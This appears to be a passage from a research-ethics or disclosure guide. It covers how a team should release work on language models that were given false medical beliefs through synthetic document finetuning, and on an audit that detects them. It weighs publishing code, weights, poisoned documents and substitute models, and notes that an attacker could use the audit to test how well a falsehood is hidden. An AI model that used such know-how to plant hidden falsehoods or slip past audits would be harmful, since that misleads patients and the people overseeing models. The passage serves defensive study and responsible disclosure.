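|---|---|---|
| The finding that standard tests miss the falsehood | Publish | None |
| The audit, with its code and error rates | Publish | None |
| The training code | Publish, set up for harmless claims | They must supply their own claims |
| The false medical documents | Withhold, but describe their number and types | They can't repeat the exact experiment |
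| The chatbot's answers | Publish the labels and scores, and remove the dangerous advice | They can check the calculations but not every label |
| The altered medical weights | Share with a few audit groups | Most must use a substitute |
| Substitute weights with harmless claims | Publish after testing | They can test the audit on a similar model |
| A control model trained on true documents | Publish | They can separate the effect of the falsehood from that of the training |

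The audit is worth publishing even though an attacker could use it to check whether a falsehood is well hidden. Developers have many models to screen and need the tool now, while an attacker who uses it still has to find a way past it. The team should report how often the audit misses a falsehood, so that nobody treats a clean result as proof that a model has none.

Publishing the training code is a closer decision. SDF has been public since 2025, so code that only repeats the known procedure adds little beyond convenience. If the team had found a way to make the belief much harder to detect, that part of the code should be handled separately. They could describe the improvement, give auditors the details first, and release the code once the audit could detect the belief.

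The substitute model needs at least two harmless false claims, because falsehoods differ in how they conflict with what a model has learned. One could concern an invented medicine for an invented disease, which the original model has learned nothing about. The other could give the wrong number of bones in the adult skeleton, which contradicts its training. The team should check that the audit performs about as well on these claims as on the dangerous one. If it doesn't, the substitute is a poor test, and more groups will need access to the medical weights. The team should also check the substitute for malicious replies on unrelated subjects before uploading it.

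The control model is easy to overlook. Tian and Rizoiu trained one model on false statements about the spleen, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 8.0 percentage points. The score of a matching control trained on true statements fell by only 0.2 points less. Without that comparison, a reader might have blamed the falsehood for damage caused by the extra training. Releasing a control does the public no harm, since it contains no deliberate falsehood, though its label should include a warning that the training may have made it less reliable.

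Before publication, the team should notify the main model-hosting sites and the companies that build medical chatbots on the same open model. It can give the sites a digital fingerprint of the medical weights (a short code calculated from the file) so they can automatically block leaked copies. This works only for exact copies, because even a small change to the file changes the fingerprint. The companies can run the audit on their own products during the notice period.

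These decisions would change if the team had built a prompt-conditioned model. The substitute weights would then be as dangerous as the medical ones, because anyone who downloaded them could type in a medical falsehood. In that case, the team should keep every version of the model behind an application process or on its own servers, and publish the audit, the results and an ordinary SDF model with harmless claims for other people to test.
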